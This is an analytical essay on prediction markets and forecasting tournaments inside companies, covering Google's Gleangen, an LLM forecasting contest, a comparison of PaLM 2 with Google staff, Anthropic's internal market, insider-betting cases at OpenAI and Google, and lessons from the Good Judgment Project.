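Schwarz was also thinking of two challenges set by Google's co-founder Larry Page. In 2009 Page asked Google's self-driving car team to complete ten 100-mile routes in California autonomously within two years, and it finished three months early. In 2015 he asked for 1,000 driverless rides a week within one year, but by 2020 Waymo was completing about 50 to 200 a week. Schwarz imagined that a company-wide bet on the second target might have led an executive to ask what was wrong and change course. That might have happened, but only if the market price had fallen before the delay was obvious to everyone.

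Schwarz presented the forecasts to every senior manager who would take a meeting. One vice-president said they would help communicate the safety metrics across the company's divisions, but that this was a drawback because the division's goal was to restrict that kind of information. Waymo had become more guarded after 2017, when it sued Uber over intellectual property that it accused a former engineer of stealing.

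The vice-president understood that a price that combines what the engineers know also reveals it to anyone who can see the price. If staff expect a project to cut collisions by 30% and a month later expect only 5%, everyone with access to the market knows the project is in trouble, even if they aren't allowed to see the test results. An AI lab that limits its safety test results to a small team would have the same problem.

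No manager backed the prototype. Less than a year after joining Waymo, Schwarz went back to Google to work on supply-chain forecasting.

### How Gleangen worked

Google sent its staff home in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in April Schwarz launched Gleangen, a prediction market for all employees. Thousands of people bet on the first questions, which were about things everyone wanted to know, such as when offices would reopen in various countries and when vaccines would be available. Schwarz says that several markets gave high probabilities to new pandemic policies long before Google adopted them, but it's hard to know how impressive this is without a list of the times the markets were wrong.

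According to *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* (Schwarz and Taylor, 2021), staff could trade on questions about a probability, a date or a number. They could click once to say that the answer should be higher or lower than the current consensus, or enter their own range and say how confident they were in it.

The software turned these forecasts into offers to buy and sell. For example, someone who put the chance of an office reopening by June at 40–50% would offer to buy at 40 and sell at 50, in an amount set by their confidence. Gleangen then matched opposing offers, so staff traded with each other, as they had in Prophit. The consensus was the range between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. On one COVID-19 question, it swung between 10% and 90% over nine months.

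Good forecasters earned badges and places on a leaderboard. They could also stake more on each forecast, which gave them more influence over the consensus. Schwarz later got approval for valuable prizes. Schwarz and Taylor advise companies to start with questions that resolve within a quarter rather than a year, so people find out sooner what they got wrong.

The same post includes a calibration graph for Gleangen's first 200 probability questions and describes the market as "fairly accurate". Astral Codex Ten's forecasting column, *Mantic Monday*, said it was unclear whether the graph showed overconfidence or underconfidence, but suggested that traders in a real-money market would have corrected the calibration errors.

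The graph covers only 200 questions, so it isn't conclusive. It sorts them by probability into ten groups, so a typical group would have about 20 questions. Even if every event in a group that size had a 50% chance, the share that happened would typically differ from 50% by about 11 percentage points through luck alone.

### Many bettors and few managers

By late 2022 about 15,000 people, or 8% of Google's employees, had placed a bet on Gleangen. That was ten times as many as had bet on Prophit. Gleangen had over 1,000 traders a month, more than the public forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold had at the time, although this means most of the 15,000 weren't regulars.

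Attracting participants took a lot of work. Schwarz posted so many links to Gleangen on Google's internal memes that people asked for it to stop, and once spent a weekend hanging flyers in bathrooms across the company's Bay Area campuses. Like Prophit's founders, Schwarz used entertaining questions to win people over, according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026).

Questions about Google's main businesses attracted less interest. Over 18 months, Schwarz wrote more than a thousand questions, or about 13 a week, while working full-time on supply chains. Anyone at Google could propose a question, but a team of moderators checked and amended the proposals because, according to Astral Codex Ten, most people are terrible at writing questions with objective answers.

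Schwarz also bet on those thousand questions and decided how they resolved. This may have been the only way to keep the market going, and with play money it probably did little harm. But a lab that offered serious prizes would want different people writing the questions, betting on them and judging the answers.

All this happened with little official support. Google still had its 20% time policy, but none of Schwarz's three managers in this period approved of spending a day a week on Gleangen. More than 20 colleagues who volunteered to help couldn't get approval either. Gleangen didn't become Schwarz's full-time job until early 2022.

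Managers were friendlier than the vice-president at Waymo had been, but they made little use of the forecasts. Schwarz ran trials with one division after another, including the smart-home company Nest and the quantum computing team, and most managers were supportive but few would commit any resources. In December 2021 the Google employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten saw no evidence that executives paid much attention to Gleangen when making decisions. Its most popular use was predicting when employees would have to return to the office.

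### Why the data-centre planners said no

Google's data-centre planners should have been ideal customers for the prediction market. Google uses their forecasts to decide how many computers and how much power and land to buy. It can waste hundreds of millions of dollars on unneeded capacity if the forecasts are too high, and core products such as advertising can run out of computing power if they're too low.

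Schwarz, who worked on these forecasts, proposed using Gleangen to improve them. According to Asterisk, most of the managers accepted that it would make the forecasts more accurate, but they were still hard to persuade because accuracy wasn't their top priority. Hundreds of people on many teams produced and used the forecasts, and the managers had incentives to make the process transparent, adjustable, accountable and compatible with Google's other systems.

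A market price does poorly on most of these counts. Suppose a planner uses a spreadsheet to forecast that a product will need 40,000 machines, and it needs 50,000. The planner can look for the wrong assumption, correct it and explain the correction to the finance team. If the 40,000 came from a market, there is no assumption to correct and no particular person to ask. And if a director says that a launch has moved forward, the planner can update the spreadsheet that afternoon, but can change a market price only by betting.

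The forecasts also helped Google decide which parts of the business would get scarce computing power. If two divisions each needed 10,000 machines and only 15,000 were available, the official forecast, after some argument, might be 9,000 for one and 6,000 for the other. Everyone involved would know that this was really a decision about priorities. A market that forecast the actual need of 10,000 each would reopen the argument, and the managers would have to deal with it.

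So the managers had sensible reasons to refuse. Google would have got most of the benefit from better forecasts, and they would have got most of the disruption. Schwarz blames poor salesmanship, and in particular a failure to follow Cowgill's advice about treating managers as clients. That may be part of it, but a better pitch wouldn't have changed what the managers' own bosses rewarded them for. (Nobody tested whether Gleangen would actually have beaten the planners. The results from Ford suggest that it might have helped, especially if Google had combined the two forecasts.)

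### The LLM Forecasting Contest

Schwarz read OpenAI's technical report on its language model GPT-3 shortly after launching Gleangen in 2020. By early 2022, Schwarz was convinced that developing LLMs well was the most important challenge Google faced, and went to see the leads of the main LLM teams in Google Research. The teams were then called LaMDA, after Google's conversational model.

Together they designed the LLM Forecasting Contest, which ran on Gleangen and must have started around June 2022. Some questions were about technical milestones, such as "How many parameters will the next LaMDA model have?" (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) The others were about adding LLMs to Google's products, such as "Will Google integrate LLMs into Gmail by Spring 2023?" Schwarz got a budget for prizes to encourage more people to take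 part.

The design was promising because the people who knew most about Google's models had helped choose the questions, and thousands of employees already knew how to use the market. But Schwarz doesn't report how many people entered, how much they could win or how accurate their forecasts were, so we can't tell from his account whether AI researchers are good at forecasting their own work.

On 30 November 2022, about six months into the contest, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google's top executives scrambled to respond to its success. Schwarz says that most employees who worked closely on LLMs or had used LaMDA internally were much less surprised than management. If that's right, people at Google already knew how capable these systems had become, but that knowledge hadn't reached management.

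The evidence for this could be firmer. Schwarz had left Google that October to become chief technology officer of Metaculus, so he wasn't there to see the reaction. People also tend to remember being less surprised than they were. Dated forecasts can correct for this, and the contest had been collecting them for six months, but not on the questions that would have helped here.

Schwarz realised that the contest had produced little that executives needed. They would have wanted to know whether Microsoft would put LLMs into Outlook, its email program, by spring 2023, and how many parameters OpenAI's next GPT model would have. Contestants had instead forecast almost exactly the same things about Google.

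The Gmail question was also an odd one to put to executives, because they could decide the answer, whereas nobody at Google could decide what Microsoft would do with Outlook. If staff gave the launch a 20% chance, they would mostly be forecasting what the executives would do. That forecast could still have been useful as a warning that Google was moving slowly, but an executive who disliked it could order the launch.

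### Asking about rivals instead

Schwarz concludes from this that companies forecasting their own progress have to solve difficult operational problems and understand the awkward position of their managers, while forecasting competitors' progress "has almost none of these problems".

Betting on other companies' products avoids the office politics of betting on Google's own. Google's staff have no access to Microsoft's internal data, so when they bet on Outlook, no vice-president at Google loses control of anything. No manager at Google looks bad if Outlook is late, and no bettor can win by slowing it down. The forecasts may also be less biased, since Prophit's traders were far too optimistic about Google's own deadlines and somewhat too pessimistic about events outside the company.

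Questions about rivals also largely avoid the problem with the executive-hire forecast, which became wrong because management reacted to it. In a Hacker News discussion of the Asterisk article, Schwarz argued that forecasts about competitors or regulators avoid this problem unless employees also manipulate the outside world. Another commenter replied that they might, since people at rival firms often know each other and a bettor could arrange a result with a friend at the other company to win the prize.

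With small prizes, that kind of plot doesn't seem very likely. Leaks are a more realistic worry. If a friend at OpenAI lets slip a release date to a Google researcher, a market on OpenAI's releases rewards the researcher for betting on it, and Google's lawyers might object to the company having built a system that does this.

Some questions about rivals also never get an answer. Schwarz's example of a question that executives needed answered was about the parameters of the next GPT model. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size from its March 2023 technical report, so that question could not have been resolved from the report. Google could have resolved the same question about its own model, LaMDA, by counting the parameters.

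A bigger drawback is that Google's staff know much less about OpenAI than about Google, which weakens the case for asking them rather than outsiders. Google's researchers do know how long it takes to train a large model and what tends to go wrong, so they may have some advantage over the public in forecasting OpenAI, but surely a smaller one than in forecasting LaMDA. These questions are also very hard. Schwarz told Collier, in *Behind the scenes* (2026), that the best forecasters aren't much better than chance on questions about the future of AI.

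Executives also might not have paid attention. Prophit had some questions about competitors, and Google's managers still didn't use its prices to run the company. The best evidence against Schwarz's lesson comes from Schwarz's later work. Schwarz writes in Asterisk that Metaculus has made thousands of well-calibrated forecasts about global risks, health and technology over more than ten years, "with minimal institutional impact". Those forecasts didn't threaten managers at the organisations that could have used them, but the organisations mostly ignored them.

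Schwarz's preferred questions also probably wouldn't have warned Google about ChatGPT. The surprise was how popular a simple chatbot became, and a forecast about Outlook or the size of the next GPT model wouldn't have revealed that. Someone would have had to think to ask whether OpenAI would release a chatbot and how many people would use it. Schwarz has since noticed a similar weakness in public prediction markets, which help people monitor known risks but don't detect new ones.

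Google would probably have learned most by asking its staff about both Microsoft and Google. Suppose that in August 2022 they had given Outlook a 70% chance of getting an LLM by spring and Gmail a 20% chance. Neither forecast is very alarming alone, but together they imply that Google is probably about to fall behind. Executives would then have wanted to know whether LaMDA was ready to release, which only Google's own staff could have told them.

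An AI lab that needs to forecast whether its next model will be able to help someone build a weapon has to ask its own researchers about their own work. It can't avoid the internal politics by asking about a competitor's model instead, so it faces all the difficulties that Schwarz found at Waymo and Google.

### Gleangen's bettors against PaLM 2

Google could also use Gleangen's records to compare its staff with one of its language models. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) tested PaLM 2, a Google model released in 2023, on questions that Gleangen's traders had already answered. The result is now mainly of historical interest. By mid-2026, several AI systems were scoring above the median superforecaster on ForecastBench, a public leaderboard, as Schwarz says in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

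The researchers removed every question about Google's internal affairs, because PaLM 2 couldn't have had any information about them. That eliminated five of Gleangen's nine categories and left COVID-19, finance, the technology industry and a miscellaneous group. They split the remaining 692 questions into a main set of 351 and a second set of 341 to check the results.

For the test to be fair, people and the model needed roughly the same information. A Google engineer told the researchers that PaLM 2's initial training data ended in July 2022, so they compared forecasts as of 1 August 2022. The main set had 78 questions open that day. The researchers took the midpoint between Gleangen's highest offer to buy and lowest offer to sell as the human forecast.

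They tested PaLM 2 with a simple prompt containing the details of the question, a longer prompt from an earlier study, and five strategies based on advice for human forecasters. One strategy had the model consider how often similar events had happened before, and another averaged the answers of several invented characters. These are the Brier scores for the main set. The weighted score averages the two columns before it, so that events that happened and events that didn't count equally.

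| Forecast | Brier score | Events that happened | Events that didn't | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleangen's traders | 0.133 | 0.259 | 0.090 | 0.175 |
| PaLM 2, simple prompt | 0.122 | 0.341 | 0.050 | 0.196 |
| PaLM 2, with news headlines | 0.124 | 0.335 | 0.055 | 0.195 |
| PaLM 2, longer prompt | 0.148 | 0.333 | 0.086 | 0.210 |
| PaLM 2, arguing both sides | 0.155 | 0.341 | 0.091 | 0.216 |
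| PaLM 2, past frequencies | 0.156 | 0.455 | 0.053 | 0.254 |
| PaLM 2, average of characters | 0.171 | 0.218 | 0.154 | 0.186 |
| PaLM 2, breaking the event into steps | 0.190 | 0.238 | 0.173 | 0.205 |

The simple prompt beat Gleangen's traders, and none of the more elaborate strategies improved on it. Its lead was larger in the second set, where it scored 0.106 and the traders scored 0.141 (lower is better).

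Pratt and colleagues don't believe that PaLM 2 was the better forecaster. They argue that it tended to give low probabilities, which happened to suit a set of questions where most answers were no. To test this, they reworded each question to ask about the opposite outcome. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but PaLM 2's added up to only about 86% on average, and the forecasts implied by the reworded questions had a much worse Brier score of 0.181. On the weighted score, Gleangen's traders came first.

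The rewording test is convincing evidence that PaLM 2's forecasts depended too much on a question's wording. But a habit of giving low numbers can't fully explain its good result. The scores imply that about a quarter of the 78 events happened. Someone who knew this and said 25% every time would have scored about 0.19, far worse than PaLM 2's 0.122. PaLM 2 must therefore have had some ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

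More seriously, the weighted score isn't a proper scoring rule. When only a quarter of events happen, it counts each event that happens three times as heavily as each one that doesn't. A forecaster who believes an event has a 25% chance then gets the best expected score by saying 50%. The weighted score therefore favours higher forecasts, and Gleangen's average forecast was 33%, compared with 25% for PaLM 2 with the simple prompt.

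Some of that gap may come from how the researchers derived forecasts from the market. If the highest offer to buy was 2% and the lowest offer to sell was 40%, they recorded the midpoint, 21%, as the forecast, although perhaps nobody at Google believed that number. This would worsen the traders' Brier score most on unlikely events that few people had bet on.

On the ordinary Brier score, a simple prompt to a 2023 model did at least as well as Google's staff, although 78 questions on a single date are weak evidence about a small difference. Schwarz summarized this paper and several others by saying that AI forecasts were "not nearly as accurate as a human crowd", which understates PaLM 2's accuracy.

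The study left out the internal questions, so it can't show whether Google's staff were good at forecasting Google's own models. The largest of its four categories was questions about the technology industry. These are the closest to the questions about rivals that Schwarz wished the contest had included, but the main results combine them with questions about COVID-19 and finance.

### Gleangen since 2022

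Gleangen became an official part of Google's behavioural economics team shortly after the LLM contest began. In August 2024 the team was still trying to make it useful to senior management, according to Asterisk. Pratt and colleagues wrote that year that more than 2,000 employees trade on it. That figure is far below 15,000, but it probably doesn't count everyone who had ever placed a bet.

Gleangen still seems to be operating. In December 2025 The Deep View, a technology newsletter citing another outlet's reporting, said that Google's employees could bet play money on questions such as when a team would finish a project. In 2026 Schwarz called Gleangen "Google's current internal prediction market" in Asterisk and told The Transcript Desk that it was still running, though Schwarz had left the company almost four years earlier. Neither account says whether executives now use the forecasts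 or whether Google has held another contest on AI.

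## Anthropic's internal market and the limits on betting outside

In June 2024 Keri Warr, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, gave a talk about building a prediction market for the company's employees. The talk was at Manifest, a forecasting festival hosted by the public prediction site Manifold. According to the schedule, it covered the principles that make such a market useful: simplicity, "a focus on decision-makers", and a balance between collaboration and competition.

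At Google, thousands of people bet but few managers used the results, and Cowgill and Schwarz both concluded that prediction markets should focus on decision-makers. It is unclear how Anthropic applies this lesson. Managers might choose the questions, or someone might send them the prices every week.

Competition conflicts with collaboration in any market among colleagues, because people can earn points by withholding bad news until they've placed their bets. Suppose an engineer learns on Monday morning that a training run has failed, while the lab's market still gives the model an 80% chance of being ready by June. Telling the team straight away earns the engineer nothing, because everyone else can trade on the news too. If the engineer first pushes the price down to 15%, and the model is late, the bet gains 145 points (using the automated market maker described earlier, with b = 100). A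 five-minute delay is harmless, but someone hoping for a better price might wait for days.

One attendee wrote down two warnings about internal markets in brief notes on the personal site kb.iter.ca (2024): too much gamification can be bad, and people shouldn't be distracted from important work. The attendee didn't name the speaker. The warnings most likely came from Warr's talk, but they may have come from one by Ben Mann, another Anthropic employee, which the attendee also seems to have gone to that day.

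The worry about distraction is reasonable. If 200 people each spend 15 minutes a week on a market, together they spend 50 hours, which is more than one full-time researcher works in a week.

In December 2025 The Deep View cited a report by The Information that Anthropic's employees could bet play money on things like when a team would finish a project. These accounts don't give the number of traders, the full text of any question, the prizes, if any, or the accuracy of the forecasts. They also don't report who can see the prices or whether the company has ever changed a decision because of one.

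It would be especially useful to know whether Anthropic has asked its staff to bet on dangerous capabilities. Mann's talk at Manifest was about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which calls for stronger safeguards when models reach certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds. Anthropic therefore has to anticipate when its models will reach those thresholds, and an internal market is one way to forecast this. But the descriptions of the two talks don't connect the market to the policy, and bets on project deadlines are very different from bets on whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

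### Other AI labs

The Deep View mentions only Google and Anthropic as having built internal markets. This is weak evidence that OpenAI, Meta and xAI have none, because a play-money market open only to staff may leave no public trace. Anthropic's became known because an employee gave a talk about it, and Schwarz's account of Google's LLM contest came out two years after the contest began. Google DeepMind is part of Google, so its researchers can presumably bet on Gleangen, but it isn't clear whether they have ever had their own competition.

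### OpenAI's dismissal of an employee

The best documented bets by OpenAI staff, or at least the ones with consequences, were on public markets. The Deep View puts monthly wagers on these markets at $100 million in early 2024 and $13 billion by the end of 2025. Someone who knows when a lab will release its next model can now bet real money on that date.

In December 2025, The Information reported that a handful of Polymarket accounts had bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them. The bets look suspicious but don't prove that anyone had inside information. When enough people guess release dates, some will be right, and reporters will look at the winners. The Deep View doubted that an OpenAI employee would risk their job for a few thousand dollars.

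In early 2026 OpenAI updated its rules to ban staff from using confidential information to bet on sites like Polymarket and Kalshi, and then fired a worker who broke the ban, according to Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026). Semafor doesn't name the worker or describe the bets, so there is no good reason to connect the dismissal to the four accounts.

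Semafor contacted more than 100 companies, law firms, banks and other businesses and found that few had explicit rules on prediction markets. Existing rules differ in scope. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* contrasts the gunmaker Smith & Wesson, which bars employees from any bet connected to the company, with OpenAI, which bars only bets where inside knowledge gives an unfair advantage. OpenAI's rule is fairer to employees without inside knowledge, but enforcing it requires the company to work out what each bettor knew.

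Even the stricter kind of rule could miss some bets by AI lab employees. Kalshi runs a market on which company will have the top model on a public leaderboard. An OpenAI researcher who has seen an unreleased model beat Google's best could bet against Google and argue that the bet wasn't about OpenAI.

### The case against a Google engineer

The sums in the Google case are much larger. On 27 May 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer who lives in Switzerland. They allege that he used unpublished data from Google's "Year in Search", its annual list of trending searches, to bet on Polymarket under the name "AlphaRaccoon". No court has found him guilty.

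The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that a Google employee risked $2,754,092 between mid-October and early December 2025 and made a profit of about $1.2 million. It charges him with commodities fraud, which carries a maximum sentence of 10 years, and with wire fraud and money laundering, which carry a maximum of 20 years each. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission has also sued him, according to CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*.

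Spagnuolo's bets show how much the internal data was worth. Prosecutors say he first bet that the rapper Kendrick Lamar would be the year's most searched person, then switched to the singer D4vd when Google's data changed (AP, *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million*, 2026). Polymarket's traders gave D4vd almost no chance, but he finished first.

Most of the money seems to have gone on safer bets. Fortune (2026) reports an alleged wager of $937,688 that Bianca Censori, the wife of the rapper Kanye West, would not come first, at an implied probability of about 85%. Fortune doesn't make clear which outcome had the 85%, but it was almost certainly the one he bet on. Contracts bought at 85 cents would have made about $165,000, whereas contracts bought at 15 cents would have made $5.3 million, over four times his alleged profit from all the bets together.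 He therefore seems to have made much of his money by betting against outcomes that the market thought unlikely and he knew would not happen. A lab's staff could do the same with a release date that they know has slipped.

Google told AP that the engineer had used "a tool available to all employees", although prosecutors say the tool carried a red "Google Confidential" banner. Google put him on leave and called the bets a serious breach of its policies. If Google's description is right, a very large number of employees could have placed the same bets, and the company was mostly trusting them not to do so.

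### Whether the bets broke the law

The commodities charge depends on misappropriation, which here means that an employee breaks a duty of confidentiality to the company by trading on its information. The defence disputes whether US commodities law covers these bets. Prosecutors treat them as swaps, a class of financial contract. A contract on an event counts as a swap only if the event has a potential "financial, economic, or commercial consequence".

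Prosecutors say Google's search data meets that description. According to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), the complaint alleges that Google could lose media interest, user engagement and advertising revenue if the results were disclosed early.

On 2 September 2026 Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. They argue that if his bets were swaps, a charity raffle would be one too; that the data had no commercial value to Google; and that the United States has no authority over an Italian citizen in Zurich betting on a platform officially run from Panama. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) cites a Wired report that he isn't outright denying that he profited from inside information. The motion appears undecided.

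The same court has since issued two rulings with different implications. On 26 October a judge refused to dismiss charges against a soldier accused of betting on the US operation to capture Venezuela's president. Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026) explains that the judge accepted the misappropriation theory but left the question of whether the bets were swaps for trial. The Block's *New York federal judge denies Novig's injunction bid* (2026) reports that in November a different judge found that sports contracts on the site Novig were not swaps.

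The Novig ruling helps Spagnuolo a little, but it was a preliminary decision about state gambling law. A sports result is also less obviously tied to a company's revenue than the company's own data is. Even if he won the argument about swaps, he could still face the wire fraud charge, which depends more on whether Google's data counts as property. An AI researcher who bet on a secret test result would probably find it harder to argue that the information had no commercial value, since companies choose between models partly by performance.

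### Why valuable forecasts are also sensitive

A lab has little reason to ask its researchers for forecasts that only repeat what the public already thinks. The further the researchers' probability is from the public's, the more the lab learns, and the more money someone could make by betting in an outside market.

Suppose a lab's researchers correctly put the chance of a release by June at 90%, while Polymarket has it at 40%. Using the researchers' forecast instead of Polymarket's improves the expected Brier score by the square of the gap, or 0.25. Buying the contract on Polymarket for 40 cents earns an expected 50 cents, which is the gap itself. Both gains are zero when the two probabilities are equal. So if a lab picks questions on which its staff know much more than the public, a gambler could profit from the answers wherever an outside market covers the same questions.

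Some labs' most important questions do fall into that gap. For example, nobody on a public site is likely to offer a contract on the result of a confidential safety test. But project deadlines, the only subject the press reports mention for Anthropic's market, are often close to the release dates that people already bet on.

Insiders who bet on prediction markets profit at the expense of traders who know less, and an employee with money on a release date has a reason to delay or rush the release. Some supporters of these markets think insiders should be free to bet anyway, because their trades move the public price towards the truth. That argument has some appeal for AI, since outsiders would love to know what the labs know. AP reports that Polymarket recently rewrote its rules to forbid trading by anyone who might have confidential information about an event or could influence it.

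### What play money does and doesn't solve

An internal market with play money gives staff a permitted way to use what they know. Nobody loses money to a better-informed colleague, the forecasts go to the company instead of the public, and the company can keep a record of every trade. People also have much less reason to cheat, as long as any prizes are small.

Small prizes won't stop anyone from pursuing a million-dollar profit on Polymarket, and an internal market could make outside betting easier. Suppose Google had run a Year in Search question on Gleangen. A few people who had looked at the data would have pushed up D4vd's price, and every employee could then have compared it with Polymarket's price without opening the confidential tool or understanding the data, because both prices are probabilities of the same event. Any lab with an internal market should therefore treat its prices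 as confidential and make clear that using them to bet elsewhere breaks the rules.

Prices can also give away secrets inside the company. Suppose about one project in ten at a lab is in serious trouble, and only a small team knows which ones. A sudden fall in the price of an on-time finish happens for 80% of the troubled projects and, because of rumours and careless trades, for 5% of the healthy ones. Anyone who sees such a fall can work out the chance that the project is in trouble:

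(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64

They have gone from 10% to 64% without seeing any documents or hearing anything from the small team. The vice-president at Waymo saw this problem in Schwarz's prototype. Sometimes the question alone reveals confidential information. Everyone who sees a market on whether the lab will finish buying a certain startup learns that the lab is trying to buy it.

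The problem gets worse if a company has publicly traded shares, because of the insider-trading worry that kept Prophit away from Google's advertising revenue. According to Intelligize, Anthropic is preparing for a stock market listing and considering requiring ordinary employees to sell their shares through prearranged plans. Anthropic's lawyers would have much the same worry if its internal market showed everyone that an important model was running late.

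A lab could limit each market to people who already have access to the information. That would protect the secret but exclude people elsewhere in the company who might know something useful, and six traders who attend the same meetings would learn little from one another. The lab can't really hide the price from traders either, because they need it to decide whether to buy or sell. In a tournament, forecasters can each give a probability without seeing anyone else's, so the organiser can share the combined forecast with only a few people.

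## What superforecasters advise about running competitions inside organisations

Michael Story, whom Good Judgment introduces on its website as a Superforecaster and its managing director, mostly advises companies against running internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments. In *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, Story writes that keen leaders often want to set one up and are nearly always advised not to. Samotsvety reached a similar view of internal markets in 2021.

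People listen to superforecasters on this subject mainly because one large experiment showed that some ways of organising forecasters work much better than others.

### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA paid five university teams to compete at forecasting world events. Each team could recruit, train and combine its forecasters however it liked. The Good Judgment Project, run by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won every year. It collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019).

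The project was also a series of randomised experiments. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, which covered 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The first year began with 2,246 people, all of whom had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed about two hours of psychological and political tests to get in.

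The researchers gave some volunteers 45 minutes of training in imagining scenarios, gave others 45 minutes of training in probability, and gave the rest no training. They also had some people forecast alone, some forecast alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, some join teams of up to 25, and some trade in a prediction market. In the second year they put the 60 best performers, about the top 2%, into five elite teams of 12, and called them superforecasters for the first time.

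Volunteers earned $150 in the first year and $250 in the second if they answered enough questions, regardless of accuracy. Only 7% dropped out in the first year and 3% in the second. At Google, by contrast, nearly two-thirds of Prophit's traders in one quarter didn't trade in the next. The entry tests had probably put off anyone who wasn't keen, and few companies could ask their staff to take two hours of tests before joining a competition.

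Here are the average scores from the second year for questions that stayed open for at least a month. They use the original Brier scale, which runs from 0 to 2. Giving every possible answer the same probability would have scored about 0.53.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
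| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the first week a question was open, superforecasters were about as accurate as untrained people working alone were in the last week, when far more news was available.

### What made the forecasts better

Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, estimate that recruiting and keeping better forecasters, training them, and having them work in teams or markets each improved accuracy by about 10%, and that better ways of combining the forecasts improved it by 35%. These figures have different baselines, so they can't be added together, but the project's best combined forecasts beat the plain average of untrained people working alone by 60%.

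The training is the easiest of these to copy. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that the training improved Brier scores by 6–11% over the four years. When trained forecasters noted which principles they had used, only comparison with similar events was associated with significantly better scores. Kokotajlo wonders whether questions with an obvious comparison are easier. If so, the advice to make such comparisons may help less with AI, where it's often hard to find a good comparison for a new model's abilities.

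The team result is hard to interpret because the scores in the table are averages over individual forecasters, and people can improve their own scores by copying each other without improving the group's forecast. For example, if the three researchers who gave a model a 30%, 60% and 90% chance of passing a test all settled on 60% after talking, and the model passed, their mean score would improve from 0.22 to 0.16 (on the modern 0-to-1 scale), but their average forecast would still be 60%. Copying probably partly explains why people who could see others' forecasts beat people who couldn't. Teams did better still, but they also exchanged news articles and criticised each other's reasoning, so they probably produced some new insight as well.

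No one can tell from the experiment how much of the superforecasters' lead came from talent, because the researchers chose them for their scores rather than at random. The superforecasters also had better colleagues and a flattering title, and they worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams.

Tetlock's method of combining forecasts, described earlier, was fairly simple. It converted each probability to odds, took the geometric mean and raised the result to a power estimated from earlier data. For example, forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80% are odds of 1.5, 2.33 and 4. Their geometric mean is 2.41, which is a probability of 71%. If the power is 2, squaring 2.41 gives odds of 5.8, so the combined forecast is 85%.

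A company should be careful about copying extremizing, the final step of moving a forecast further from 50%, because staff at one lab may all have seen the same test results. One expert told Kokotajlo that, in light of later data, extremizing's success in the tournament looked like a fluke.

The project's evidence on teams and markets is inconsistent. Tetlock and colleagues found that both helped by roughly the same amount. But Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting*, which Samotsvety quotes, reports that markets beat ordinary teams by about 20% and that teams of superforecasters beat markets by 15–30%. Tetlock accepts that thin trading may have made the markets less accurate, and trading would be even thinner in a market inside an AI lab.

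### Superforecasters and intelligence analysts

On 139 questions in 2013 and 2014, the Good Judgment Project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than a prediction market inside the US intelligence community, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who both work for Good Judgment. That method combined superforecasters with ordinary forecasters, and nobody has data on whether individual superforecasters were better than individual analysts. The evidence therefore doesn't quite support the claim that helped make superforecasters famous, which is that they beat intelligence analysts with access to secrets by about 30%.

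The consultancy Arb covered this study in a wider review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022). When both groups used prediction markets, the project's volunteers did only about as well as the analysts. Much of the 34.7% therefore probably came from how the project combined forecasts rather than from who made them. This is encouraging for companies because copying a formula is much easier than hiring superforecasters.

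### Story's case against internal tournaments

Forecasters often blame the failure of internal tournaments on office politics, uninterested leaders and ignorance. Story accepts that these play a part but finds the emphasis self-serving, since many leaders who ask about tournaments are enthusiastic. Story sees a bigger problem in that a tournament often isn't what those leaders need.

Tournament players want a fair contest with clear answers. They would be happy to forecast whether, by a certain date, North Korea will test a missile that flies more than 900 miles. A government, however, wants to know how worried it should be about North Korea and what to do. The two questions overlap a little, but an organiser who wants to keep the players will tend to choose the one about the missile.

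A tournament also produces forecasts only on questions that someone thought to ask. Story argues that one of the most useful things forecasters can do is warn about a danger nobody had considered, but they earn no points for that in a contest. Google's contest on language models missed the popularity of ChatGPT because nobody had thought to ask about it.

Story, who worked on the Good Judgment Project, also says that a tournament produces more information about its players than about the world. It shows who is well calibrated, who changes their mind sensibly and who works better in a team. Story describes the project as a study of people and observes that hardly anyone still cites its forecasts except in anecdotes about the forecasters. Nobody now needs answers to its questions about 2012, and the project's lasting product was the discovery of superforecasters.

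An organiser also has to pay for software, prizes, someone to keep people interested, and the many hours it takes to write and check questions. Story puts the total at six figures or more but doesn't itemise it. Schwarz avoided some of this cost at Google only by doing much of the work on top of another job.

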